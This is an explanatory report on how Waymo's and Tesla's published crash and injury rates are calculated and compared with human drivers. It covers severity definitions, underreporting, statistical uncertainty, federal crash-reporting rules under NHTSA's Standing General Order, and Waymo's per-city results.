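# Injury and Crash Rates of Driverless and Driver-Assist Vehicles: What the Published Figures Measure

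## How a crash rate is built, and the two kinds of vehicle it describes

Two kinds of car now do much of their own driving on public roads. One is the robotaxi, such as those Waymo runs in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, which carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. The other is a customer's own car with a driver-assist system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, General Motors' Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Waymo and Tesla both publish the number of crashes their vehicles have over a given distance, and both compare this crash rate with the rate for human drivers.

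Waymo's and Tesla's best-known safety claims are similar. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In November 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, showed shareholders a chart with the claim "85% less crashes" with FSD, according to a Reuters (2026) investigation of the company's statistics. By November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* on the critical blog Motorhead (2026), Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions, which works out to 89% fewer.

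The two companies count different things. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone, inside or outside its vehicle, reports an injury, however slight. Its figure covers driving on city streets and uses human drivers in the same areas as the comparison. Tesla counts crashes violent enough to deploy the airbags or other one-use restraints in its vehicle, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its figure covers human-supervised driving, including on highways, and uses the average vehicle in the United States as the comparison. The three-point difference between the two percentages is therefore not evidence that the cars are equally safe or that either is safer.

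### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. For crash statistics, the important difference is whether a human has to watch the road. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching under specified conditions but must stay in the seat and take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the system does all the driving under certain conditions and needs no human supervision. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars, which would drive anywhere in any conditions, do not exist yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Systems at Level 3 and above are usually called automated driving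 systems, or ADS.

A level describes a division of labour, not a degree of skill. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval for FSD (Supervised), quotes the SAE standard to this effect: the level "expresses the design intention for the feature". A very capable system is still Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise. (Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service on a modified version of FSD. Its crashes are a separate matter from those of customers' cars.)

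The dossier describes a Level 2 system that controls steering and speed and disengages as soon as the driver asks. The driver decides when to switch it on, watches for objects and events that call for a response, and intervenes when necessary. A cabin camera and a sensor in the steering wheel check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the car slows to a stop.

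A Level 2 crash rate describes a human and a system working together, so readers cannot infer the system's own error rate from it. Suppose a Level 2 fleet has one crash every 5 million miles. The system might make a mistake that would lead to a crash once every 5 million miles, with drivers who never catch one. Or it might make such a mistake every 50,000 miles, with drivers who catch 99 out of 100. Both would produce the same crash rate, but without drivers the second system would crash 100 times as often as the first.

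Tesla more or less agrees, attributing the low collision rates in its dossier to the combination of the driver's ability to take over, the system's consistency and the attention monitoring. It argues against judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone. Ten traffic-safety researchers consulted by Reuters drew a less favourable conclusion from the driver's involvement. In their view, Tesla is comparing the average human driver with another who is using FSD.

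The human driver can also make crashes more likely. IIHS points out that supervising the system is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. A Level 2 crash rate includes those effects, and nobody can subtract them to see how the software would perform alone.

Waymo's rate comes much closer to measuring the system by itself, because it uses rider-only miles, which a vehicle drives with no human driver, with or without a passenger aboard. Humans still have some role, since a Waymo vehicle in a confusing situation can contact a remote worker for extra information, but that worker is not watching the road in case the car makes a mistake.

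### Events, miles and a benchmark

The arithmetic of a crash rate is simple. Count the events, divide by the miles, and multiply by a million to get incidents per million miles. Do the same for human drivers to get a benchmark. The percentage reduction is then

reduction = 1 − (fleet rate ÷ benchmark rate).

Waymo gives a worked example from earlier in its history, when its vehicles had been in 34 crashes in which an airbag fired over 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The human benchmark was 1.649 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 71% lower. The arithmetic is simple, but it is difficult to decide which crashes and miles to count and which human drivers to use for comparison.

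Events first. Researchers grade crashes by severity, and each published figure picks out one rung of the ladder.

| Rung | What puts a crash on it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | A scrape or bump, however slight | Robotaxi companies' reports to the US government, until a rule change in 2025 |
| Property damage | Damage above a set sum, often $1,000 | The point at which US drivers generally have to tell the police |
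| Police-reported | The police file a report | Most statistics on human drivers |
| Tow-away | A truck tows at least one passenger vehicle from the scene | Tesla's estimate of the US average |
| Airbag | An airbag fires | Tesla's "major collisions"; two of Waymo's measures |
| Any injury | Anyone reports being hurt | Waymo's 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | The police record an incapacitating injury or a death | Another of Waymo's measures |
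| Death | Someone dies | The federal fatality database |

Most crashes are at the lower severity levels. About 71.7% of police-reported crashes in the 2023 national sample involved property damage only, as Tesla notes in explaining which severity level it chose. A fleet's crash rate is therefore comparable only with a benchmark for the same severity level. For example, many crashes that require a tow truck don't deploy an airbag, so a tow-away benchmark will make a fleet look safer than it is if the fleet counts only airbag crashes.

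The crash categories also don't follow a strict order of severity. A crash can injure a pedestrian without setting off an airbag, or set off an airbag without injuring anyone. In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, injury crashes outnumber airbag crashes by more than two to one, though part of that gap comes from an allowance for unreported injuries. Airbag crashes can themselves be defined in two ways. The rate for the same human drivers is 1.61 crashes per million miles if an airbag in any of the vehicles counts, but about a third lower, at 1.06, if the airbag has to be in the driver's own vehicle.

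US police forms classify injuries on the KABCO scale. K means killed, and A means an incapacitating injury, which newer forms call a suspected serious injury. B means a visible but less severe injury, C means a possible injury, such as a complaint of pain, and O means no apparent injury. "Serious injury or worse" combines K and A. As Waymo rightly points out, reporting A alone would make a technology that killed people but caused few serious nonfatal injuries look much safer than it was.

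A crash rate for a Level 2 system also needs a rule for how recently the system must have been active for a crash to count against it, because the driver may switch it off or grab the wheel a moment before impact. In a letter to federal regulators, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objects that Tesla's engagement window is five seconds, while the government's reporting order uses 30.

Human drivers often don't report crashes, sometimes to protect their insurance premiums. Robotaxi companies must report theirs or risk penalties, and their cars carry sensors that record even minor impacts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police (Blincoe et al., 2023). Both Waymo and Tesla quote those figures. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes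 and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

An underreporting adjustment raises the human benchmark to account for crashes that are never reported to police. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain the other 68%, so the true number is the police count divided by 0.68, or about 1.47 times that count. If a fleet's injury crash rate is a quarter of the police-reported human rate, it is 75% below the benchmark before the adjustment and 83% below it afterward.

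The correction for property-damage crashes is larger and less certain. If 60% of them go unreported, the benchmark is multiplied by 2.5. Elsewhere on its page, Waymo gives NHTSA's estimate as 69.7%, which would multiply the benchmark by 3.3. This is one good reason to use injury and airbag crashes rather than minor ones when comparing automated driving with human driving. No estimate of underreporting exists for airbag crashes, so Waymo leaves that benchmark as the police recorded it, but warns that some human crashes are probably missing.

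A crash rate depends on where the miles were driven as well as on which crashes are counted. Cars crash far less often per mile on highways than on city streets, so a fleet that drives more of its miles on highways will have a lower rate even if it drives no better. In North America in 2025, 63% of the FSD miles in Tesla's dossier were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles driven manually in Teslas with modern safety features. Tesla can sort its data by type of road, but it says that it cannot sort its fleet-wide data by traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that any of these might influence when a driver switches FSD on. Statisticians call it confounding when a difference in roads, drivers or conditions changes the crash rate and readers mistake that change for an effect of the system.

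Waymo and Tesla compare their vehicles with different groups of human drivers. Waymo uses police and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Tesla's US average divides the number of vehicles in a national estimate of tow-away crashes by the total miles Americans drive. Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is fair for estimating what happens when the new vehicles replace present-day traffic. Comparing a robotaxi with a sober, attentive driver requires a different benchmark, which can't be calculated from existing data. Police reports often record that a driver was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk or sober, and a crash rate requires both figures.

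### Crashes, crashed vehicles and injured people

Comparing two crash rates can mislead if they use different units, even when they cover similar roads and are otherwise similar. A rate can count crashes, vehicles in crashes, or people hurt in crashes.

If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash, involving two vehicles, in 200 miles of driving. Per 100 miles, that is half a crash but one crashed vehicle. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car, its operator knows only the robotaxi's mileage and so records one crash per 100 miles. Comparing that with the half-crash figure makes the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, even though each of them also had one crash in 100 miles.

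Official summaries usually list crashes, not vehicles, so it is easy to compare a fleet with the wrong rate. In 2022, the United States had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. These totals, which Waymo takes from a benchmark study by its own researchers, work out to 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The crashed-vehicle rate is the right benchmark for a company that counts its own vehicles and miles. Measured against the crash rate, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as the average American vehicle would look 78% worse than average.

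Counting injured people directly measures the harm that road safety aims to prevent, but it can distort comparisons between a fleet and other vehicles. Suppose two cars collide after each has driven 100 miles, and two people are hurt. If one car belongs to the fleet, the fleet's rate is two injured people per 100 miles. If both do, the rate is two per 200 miles, which is half as high even though the fleet's cars crash just as often. A growing fleet would therefore seem to improve simply because its vehicles had begun to hit each other. Dividing the number of injured people by the number of vehicles in each crash would avoid this, but it would give extra weight to crashes with few vehicles. The federal reports on automated vehicles also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, so they can't be used to calculate either rate.

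### Miles per crash

Some companies, including Tesla, invert the rate and report miles per crash. Tesla's safety page, as Electrek quoted it in 2026, gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles under FSD (Supervised) and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. This format contains the same information but makes improvements hard to compare.

Equal gains in miles per crash can correspond to different percentage reductions in crash rate. The RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for studies of this kind, gives an example that Waymo reproduces. One system drives 1,000,000 miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first system has 1 crash per million miles against 1.33, a reduction of 25%, and the second has 2 against 4, a reduction of 50%.

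"Times safer" has the same defect, because it can make a modest difference in crashes sound large. Tesla executives spent much of 2025 saying ten times safer, and the company later said seven. Out of every 100 crashes that the benchmark predicts, ten times safer leaves 10 and seven times safer leaves about 14. Waymo's 82% reduction is equivalent to about 5.6 times safer.

### How much of a rate is chance

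Crashes are rare, so a fleet can have few in a given year by chance. Analysts usually allow for this by treating the count as a Poisson variable, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the true average for a stretch of driving is λ crashes, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−λ) λ^k ÷ k!. The standard deviation is the square root of λ, so it shrinks relative to the average count as that count grows.

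A 95% confidence interval works in reverse, starting from the observed count and giving the range of true averages for which that count would not be unusually high or low. If a fleet has 3 crashes in 10 million miles, its rate is 0.3 per million miles. The exact Poisson interval for a count of 3 is 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.88 per million miles, a fourteenfold range. With 300 crashes in a billion miles, the rate is still 0.3, but the interval narrows to 0.27 to 0.34.

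A count of zero is especially easy to overread. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026. At the area's human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet no better than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time, so the Atlanta result is encouraging but weak evidence by itself. Small counts can also make a fleet look worse than it is. When IIHS recounted driverless crashes through 2024, it found Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers across four cities but 4% above it in Austin, where the data covered relatively little driving.

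The size of the human total hardly affects the precision of a comparison between robotaxi and human crash rates, even though robotaxis have driven a few hundred million miles and Americans drive trillions each year. When one Poisson rate is divided by another, the proportional error in the result is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the two crash counts. In Waymo's airbag example, a is 34. The benchmark comes from 17.8 billion miles of human driving, so b is about 29,000. The fleet therefore adds 1/34, or 0.029, to the sum under the square root, and the human drivers add 0.00003. Using the entire country as the benchmark would only reduce the human term, which is already negligible.

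Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet. For those 34 crashes, the interval is about 0.33 to 0.67 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 1.65. Waymo ran the comparison with benchmarks of different sizes and found that the error bars barely changed once the human benchmark passed 100 million miles. The difference would have been statistically significant with only 10 million human miles. The result becomes firmer with more crashes in the smaller fleet's record, which for a safe fleet takes many more miles, or with a bigger gap between the two rates. Deaths are so rare that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report them as a separate category. Waymo also pools all its driverless miles to date, which makes the estimate more stable but averages old software with new.

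A confidence interval accounts only for chance. The FSD fleet in Tesla's dossier covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, so chance has little effect on its overall figures. More miles would narrow the interval around the same skewed number, but would not correct a mismatched benchmark or a record weighted towards highway driving. The underreporting adjustment has a similar problem. It draws on several surveys and data sets, and Waymo says there is no straightforward way to calculate an interval for it.

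## Mandatory crash reports to the US government

Waymo draws the crashes in its safety figures from reports it must send to NHTSA, and IIHS used the same body of reports for its recount. NHTSA has required them since 29 June 2021, when it served Standing General Order 2021-01 on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order relies on NHTSA's power under US vehicle safety law to demand reports from manufacturers, and it is meant to help the agency spot defects early enough to investigate them and, if necessary, get the vehicles recalled. NHTSA did not design it to measure how safe the vehicles are, which explains most of the trouble analysts have when they use the reports for that purpose.

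### Who has to report, and when

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies only to the companies it names. By May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers such as Ford and Ferrari, robotaxi operators, and suppliers of parts and software, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Car owners and dealers have no duty to report. If two named companies, such as a carmaker and a software developer, share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information.

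The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle does not have to hit anything to be involved. When a robotaxi brakes hard and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi counts as involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed to the crash. Only crashes on publicly accessible US roads count.

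The system must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on counts too. At 60 mph a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so this engagement window includes some crashes in which the driver had been in sole control for a while. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, wants NHTSA to cut the window to five seconds (440 feet at 60 mph) to match a United Nations regulation that applies in Europe. Tesla already uses a five-second window in its own statistics.

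NHTSA refused to change the 30-second window. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its May notice answering public comments on the order, the agency argues that 30 seconds allows for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is driving. It adds that a new window would make later reports hard to compare with earlier ones. A long window includes crashes that had nothing to do with the system, while a short one can miss a crash in which the driver took over from a failing system and couldn't recover in time. In a comment to the agency, IIHS (2026) suggests keeping the 30-second test and also recording which level of automation was in use immediately before impact. Analysts could then separate the two situations.

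Companies must report the most serious crashes within five calendar days, and less serious robotaxi crashes by the 15th of the following month. Both deadlines run from the day the company has notice of the crash, which may be long after it happened. Notice means information from any source in any form, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the allegation. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

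### What each kind of system has to report

The duties are nearly the same for serious crashes and very different for minor ones.

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver-assist system (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died | Five days | Five days |
| Someone went to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle struck a vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
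| An airbag fired in any vehicle | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck took any vehicle away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, and the company's vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less in any other crash | No report | No report |

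A vulnerable road user is anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. Pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and motorcyclists qualify.

The first five rows apply to the crash as a whole, not only to the company's vehicle. If a Tesla on FSD hits another car and only the other car's airbag fires, Tesla has to report it. The same crash would not be a "major collision" in Tesla's published statistics, which count only restraints that fire in the Tesla. The number of airbag crashes in the federal reports would therefore differ from Tesla's number of major collisions even if both records were complete.

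The $1,000 rule mostly removes crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA added it in 2025 because, after reading thousands of reports, it had found that those about minor scrapes rarely helped its investigators. Companies must still report crashes below the threshold if the robotaxi hit something, since those are more likely to reveal a fault. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the threshold is lower than it looks, because a slight knock to a car covered in sensors can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair. If so, a company with expensive sensors could have to report a bump that a company with cheaper ones would not.

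The order doesn't cover every crash that causes a slight injury. If a driver rolls into the back of a waiting robotaxi, causing $400 of damage and leaving the passenger with a sore neck, the crash doesn't have to be reported unless the passenger goes to hospital or an airbag deploys. A Level 2 crash can damage both cars much more and still go unreported if nobody goes to hospital, no airbag deploys and no vehicle hits a vulnerable road user. The federal reports therefore can't fully count injury crashes for Level 2 systems, even if companies report every crash the order covers.

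NHTSA applies stricter reporting rules to automated driving systems because they do all of the driving. That category includes prototypes and vehicles with a safety driver, so the reports mix test cars with robotaxis that have nobody at the wheel. An analyst who wants only driverless crashes has to separate them.

### Why the counts changed in June 2025

The first amendment, in August 2021, only replaced a PDF form with a web portal, according to NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The third amendment changed which crashes companies report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written for the White House budget office, compares that amendment with the version it replaced.

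Under the earlier version, companies had one day to report a crash if someone died, someone was taken to hospital or a vulnerable road user was involved, and ten days to update the report. They had five days to report other crashes in which an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed away. Makers of Level 2 systems also had to report tow-aways, and companies with automated driving systems had to report all remaining crashes monthly, however small. Several companies might report the same crash. A company with nothing to report had to file a monthly form saying so.

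Replacing the one-day deadline with a five-day one affects how soon NHTSA hears of a crash but not how many crashes it hears of. Several of the other changes lower the totals without any change in driving:

- Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow-away, with no airbag deployment or other trigger, disappeared from the record in June 2025.
- Minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a robotaxi disappeared too, if the damage was $1,000 or less.
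- The number of reports fell relative to the number of crashes, because companies generally no longer duplicate each other's reports.

The $1,000 rule also changes the mix of reported crashes. For example, a robotaxi fleet might have 100 scrapes a month with other vehicles, each causing less than $1,000 in damage, and the robotaxi might do the hitting in 40 of them. Its operator would file 100 reports under the old rules and 40 under the new ones. The count would fall by 60%, while the share of reported scrapes in which the robotaxi hit the other vehicle would rise from 40% to 100%. A reader could mistake the first change for safer driving or the second for worse driving, but both would result from the new reporting rule.

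At the same time, NHTSA began sorting the crashes in its charts by the system in use before the crash, rather than the system the vehicle had on board. On its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that companies sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order. The charts leave out crashes for which the type of system is unknown. NHTSA keeps the data from before 16 June 2025 in a separate archive, and anyone who combines the two files to draw a trend line has to remove the older crashes that would no longer qualify.

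The number of vehicles with Level 2 features has also been growing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation estimates that more than a quarter of new vehicles had them in the 2021 model year and about a third in 2023. By 2025, one common form, which combines steering assistance with adaptive cruise control, was available on roughly half of new vehicles. More cars with these systems will produce more reports even if each car crashes no more often than before.

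### How a company finds out about a crash

A robotaxi operator owns or manages its fleet and constantly monitors it. The vehicles carry many sensors and transmit what they record, so the operator usually learns of a crash almost at once and in detail. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may hear of a crash through the car's data link, an owner's complaint, an insurance claim or a lawsuit, or not at all. Even if the owner complains, the manufacturer may not learn that the driver-assist system was on unless the owner mentions it.

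Manufacturers vary greatly in their ability to collect data from their cars remotely, and NHTSA warns that one with good telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. The agency therefore advises against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes. A low count of Level 2 crashes can mean that a system is safe, that few people use it, or that its manufacturer doesn't learn of many of the crashes.

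Even a large carmaker may not learn of a fatal crash involving its driver-assist system until weeks later. Consumer Reports (2026), the consumer testing organisation, cites two such crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise in its comments to NHTSA. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks after the crash. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, a month after the crash, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted the company. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the NTSB found that they were "never intended to serve L2 SGO requirements" and did not transmit crash data.

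Consumer Reports regards this as a serious weakness in the order. A company has to report only the crashes it has notice of, so it can avoid the duty by not collecting the relevant data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to hold any manufacturer that has the technical ability to monitor its vehicles responsible for finding and reporting their crashes. NHTSA kept the definition, replying that notice already covers information from any source, not just telemetry. That means a company can't disregard a complaint or a news story, but it doesn't help in the Ford cases, in which the company had no information from any source for weeks. NHTSA also checks police reports, media stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies have missed, but those sources often won't mention whether a driver-assist system was on.

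Even better telemetry would miss some crashes, because a severe impact can destroy the equipment that transmits the data. Senator Markey's office cites a report that this has happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. Airbag deployment is the most common trigger for a report under the current rules, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. A connected car can transmit news of a deployment automatically, but a manufacturer generally needs a person to tell it that someone went to hospital.

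### What a report records

The form's "highest severity alleged" field records the worst injury anyone is said to have suffered in the crash, not the number of people hurt. A crash that breaks one person's arm gets the same entry as one that breaks four people's arms.

The federal form records the "alleged" severity of injuries, which a company reports from whatever it has heard, whereas most human benchmarks depend on the KABCO grades that police officers give. IIHS notes that the form's categories resemble KABCO but that it is unclear whether they follow the same guidance, and it has asked NHTSA to adopt the police scale. Until NHTSA does so, a "serious" injury in these reports may not mean the same thing as a serious injury in police data.

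If a company learns something materially new about a crash in the five-day group, such as a worse injury, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA expects updates for about 9% of Level 2 crashes and 4% of crashes in the five-day group involving automated driving systems. However, companies don't have to look for new information or update monthly reports. A minor injury that a passenger first mentions weeks after a small robotaxi crash may therefore never appear in the federal data.

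NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but lets companies claim three fields as confidential business information: the system's name or version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office complained that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted details of its crashes. Fields such as the vehicle's movement before the crash, its damage and the worst injury stay public, so the office overstated the redaction when it asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details". Without the narrative, though, an outsider often can't tell how the crash happened or whether the system did anything wrong. If the system's name or version is redacted, an outsider may not know which of a company's systems was on, and so can't match the crashes to that system's miles.

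Consumer Reports argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to treat the details of a crash on a public road as confidential. IIHS, which used the narratives to grade crashes for its study, wants NHTSA to bar companies from redacting entire narratives. IIHS also questions why road names are secret in this database when other crash databases include them. NHTSA replied that federal law requires it to protect confidential business information, that it has already limited such claims to three fields, and that it will keep reviewing what companies have withheld. Under NHTSA's procedures, its chief counsel can reject a claim, but the text stays hidden until that decision. The law may well justify hiding a software version, but it is harder to see why it would justify hiding an entire account of a crash.

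In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of them. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. Late reports make a company's most recent months look safer than they were. If a fleet has 50 reportable crashes every month but 20 of the latest month's reports arrive half a year late, crashes will appear to have fallen by 40% until those reports arrive.

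### Why raw totals mislead

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have made or operate, or how far those vehicles drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. Comparing totals can therefore be very misleading. NHTSA expects 3,704 initial reports a year from 43 companies for Level 2 systems, and 5,425 from 67 companies for automated driving systems, but these totals don't show which type of system crashes more often per vehicle or per mile.

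Automated driving systems have 46% more crash reports than Level 2 systems, although they are in far fewer vehicles. Part of the reason is that the reporting rules differ. Of the 5,425 reports for automated driving systems, 2,615 are monthly reports of minor crashes, which makers of Level 2 systems never have to file. Excluding those leaves 2,810 five-day reports, 24% fewer than for Level 2 systems. The comparison is still uneven because the 2,810 include crashes that qualify only because a vehicle was towed.

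Dividing the reports by mileage reverses the ranking again. If, for illustration, automated driving systems covered 300 million miles a year and Level 2 systems covered 10 billion, there would be 9.4 five-day reports per million miles for automated driving systems and 0.37 for Level 2, a 25-fold difference in favour of Level 2. If Level 2 systems covered 50 billion miles instead, the same number of reports would give a difference of more than 120-fold. Tesla's dossier gives nearly 2 billion miles for FSD alone in 2025, but no public source gives the total for all Level 2 systems on American roads.

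Even with accurate mileage, these numbers would not allow a fair comparison between driverless and driver-assist systems. The two drive on different roads, driver-assist systems have a human supervisor, and carmakers miss an unknown share of their crashes. A report also does not imply that the vehicle caused the crash, because companies must report collisions even when another driver was entirely to blame.

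Many of the records do not describe crashes that would be counted in statistics on human drivers. IIHS discarded 25% of the unique records it examined because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving the vehicle manually or there was no crash. It judged 78% of the rest too minor for human drivers to typically report to the police. That leaves about 17 of every 100 records to compare with police data. These proportions come from robotaxi reports under the older rules. The $1,000 threshold should have raised the comparable share, but IIHS says it is unclear how closely the new reports match police-reported crashes.

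The files still contain several versions of some reports, and sometimes reports from different companies about the same crash. NHTSA supplies an identification number to link these reports, but the number can be missing or wrong if a company enters the vehicle's details incorrectly. IIHS has asked for a file with one up-to-date record per crash, which would let researchers analyse the data without weeks of cleaning. NHTSA has promised only to consider ways of presenting the data more helpfully, because research is not the order's main purpose.

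### The dispute over mileage

IIHS wants every company to report its monthly mileage by location. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal want companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as the data and methods behind their public safety claims. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation agrees that reports without mileage are of limited use for analysis, but it opposes continuing the order in its current form and wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting. It argues that the driver remains responsible and that the agency can learn of defects from owners' complaints and other reports that manufacturers already file.

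NHTSA rejected both proposals in May 2026. It kept Level 2 reporting because the reports had informed many investigations. It declined to add mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, and because the addition would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. Investigators can request a company's mileage when they follow up a crash.

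That is a reasonable defence of the order as a tool for finding defects. An investigator can learn a lot from a single crash in which a car failed to detect a motorcycle, without knowing how many miles the fleet has driven. But without mileage data, nobody outside the companies can check their published crash rates from federal data alone. A requirement to report mileage would also burden some companies more than others. Robotaxi operators already track their miles, and Waymo publishes its total, but a carmaker whose vehicles don't transmit whether a driver-assist system is on couldn't give a reliable figure.

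The industry complains more about the burden of reporting crashes than of reporting miles. NHTSA estimates the work at two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year in total, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says both the workload estimate and the forecast of 3,704 Level 2 reports are too low, because carmakers must examine every crash they hear of to decide whether it qualifies. Under a separate rule, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year from 2018 to 2022, though many of the vehicles involved had no Level 2 system. NHTSA says its forecast matches the number of reports it has been receiving.

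State regulators have shown that they can collect mileage, at least from test fleets. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report their test mileage each year and every collision that caused property damage, injury or death, with no dollar threshold. The rules did not cover Level 2 systems such as FSD. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants a national system that would prohibit separate state and local reporting. NHTSA also dislikes what it calls a patchwork of state laws, but for now it only encourages states to align their requirements with the federal ones.

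The third amendment is set to remain in force until 24 April 2028. The White House budget office must also approve any federal demand for information of this kind, and companies need not respond to a demand that lacks valid approval. The office last approved the order's reporting requirements in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA asked it to reinstate that approval for another three years, with the order unchanged.

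NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could lead it to reconsider whether companies should report mileage. The law firm Honigman reported that, under an earlier plan for the regulation, the agency would consider requiring companies to report fleet size and miles travelled. In May 2026 NHTSA said it was still planning the regulation, and that the public might be able to comment on the order's scope if it published a proposal.

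## Robotaxi operators' injury rates against local human drivers

The federal reports do not include mileage, so researchers can calculate driverless crash rates only for operators that publish their own mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. Waymo is the main one. Its Safety Impact Hub, a public web page, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, and Waymo updates the page as NHTSA releases new crash reports. The latest figures, announced in September 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026.

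| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag fires in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag fires in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's published percentages imply that its vehicles were in about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers at the benchmark rate would have been in 1,024. For crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the counts are about 80 and 437. Chance has little effect on counts this large. For example, the 95% interval for a count of 183 puts the reduction in injury crashes between about 79% and 85%.

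The estimated 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The data are strong evidence of a large reduction, but they don't measure its size precisely.

### Differences between cities

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Injury reduction | Reduction in crashes with an airbag in any vehicle |
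|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo's highest rate, in Los Angeles, is 1.7 times its lowest, in Austin, while the human rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times the rate in Phoenix. Most of the spread in the percentage reductions therefore comes from differences in the human benchmark.

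San Francisco also strongly affects the headline figure. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Waymo had about 128 injury crashes in the other four areas combined, 73% fewer than the 471 expected.

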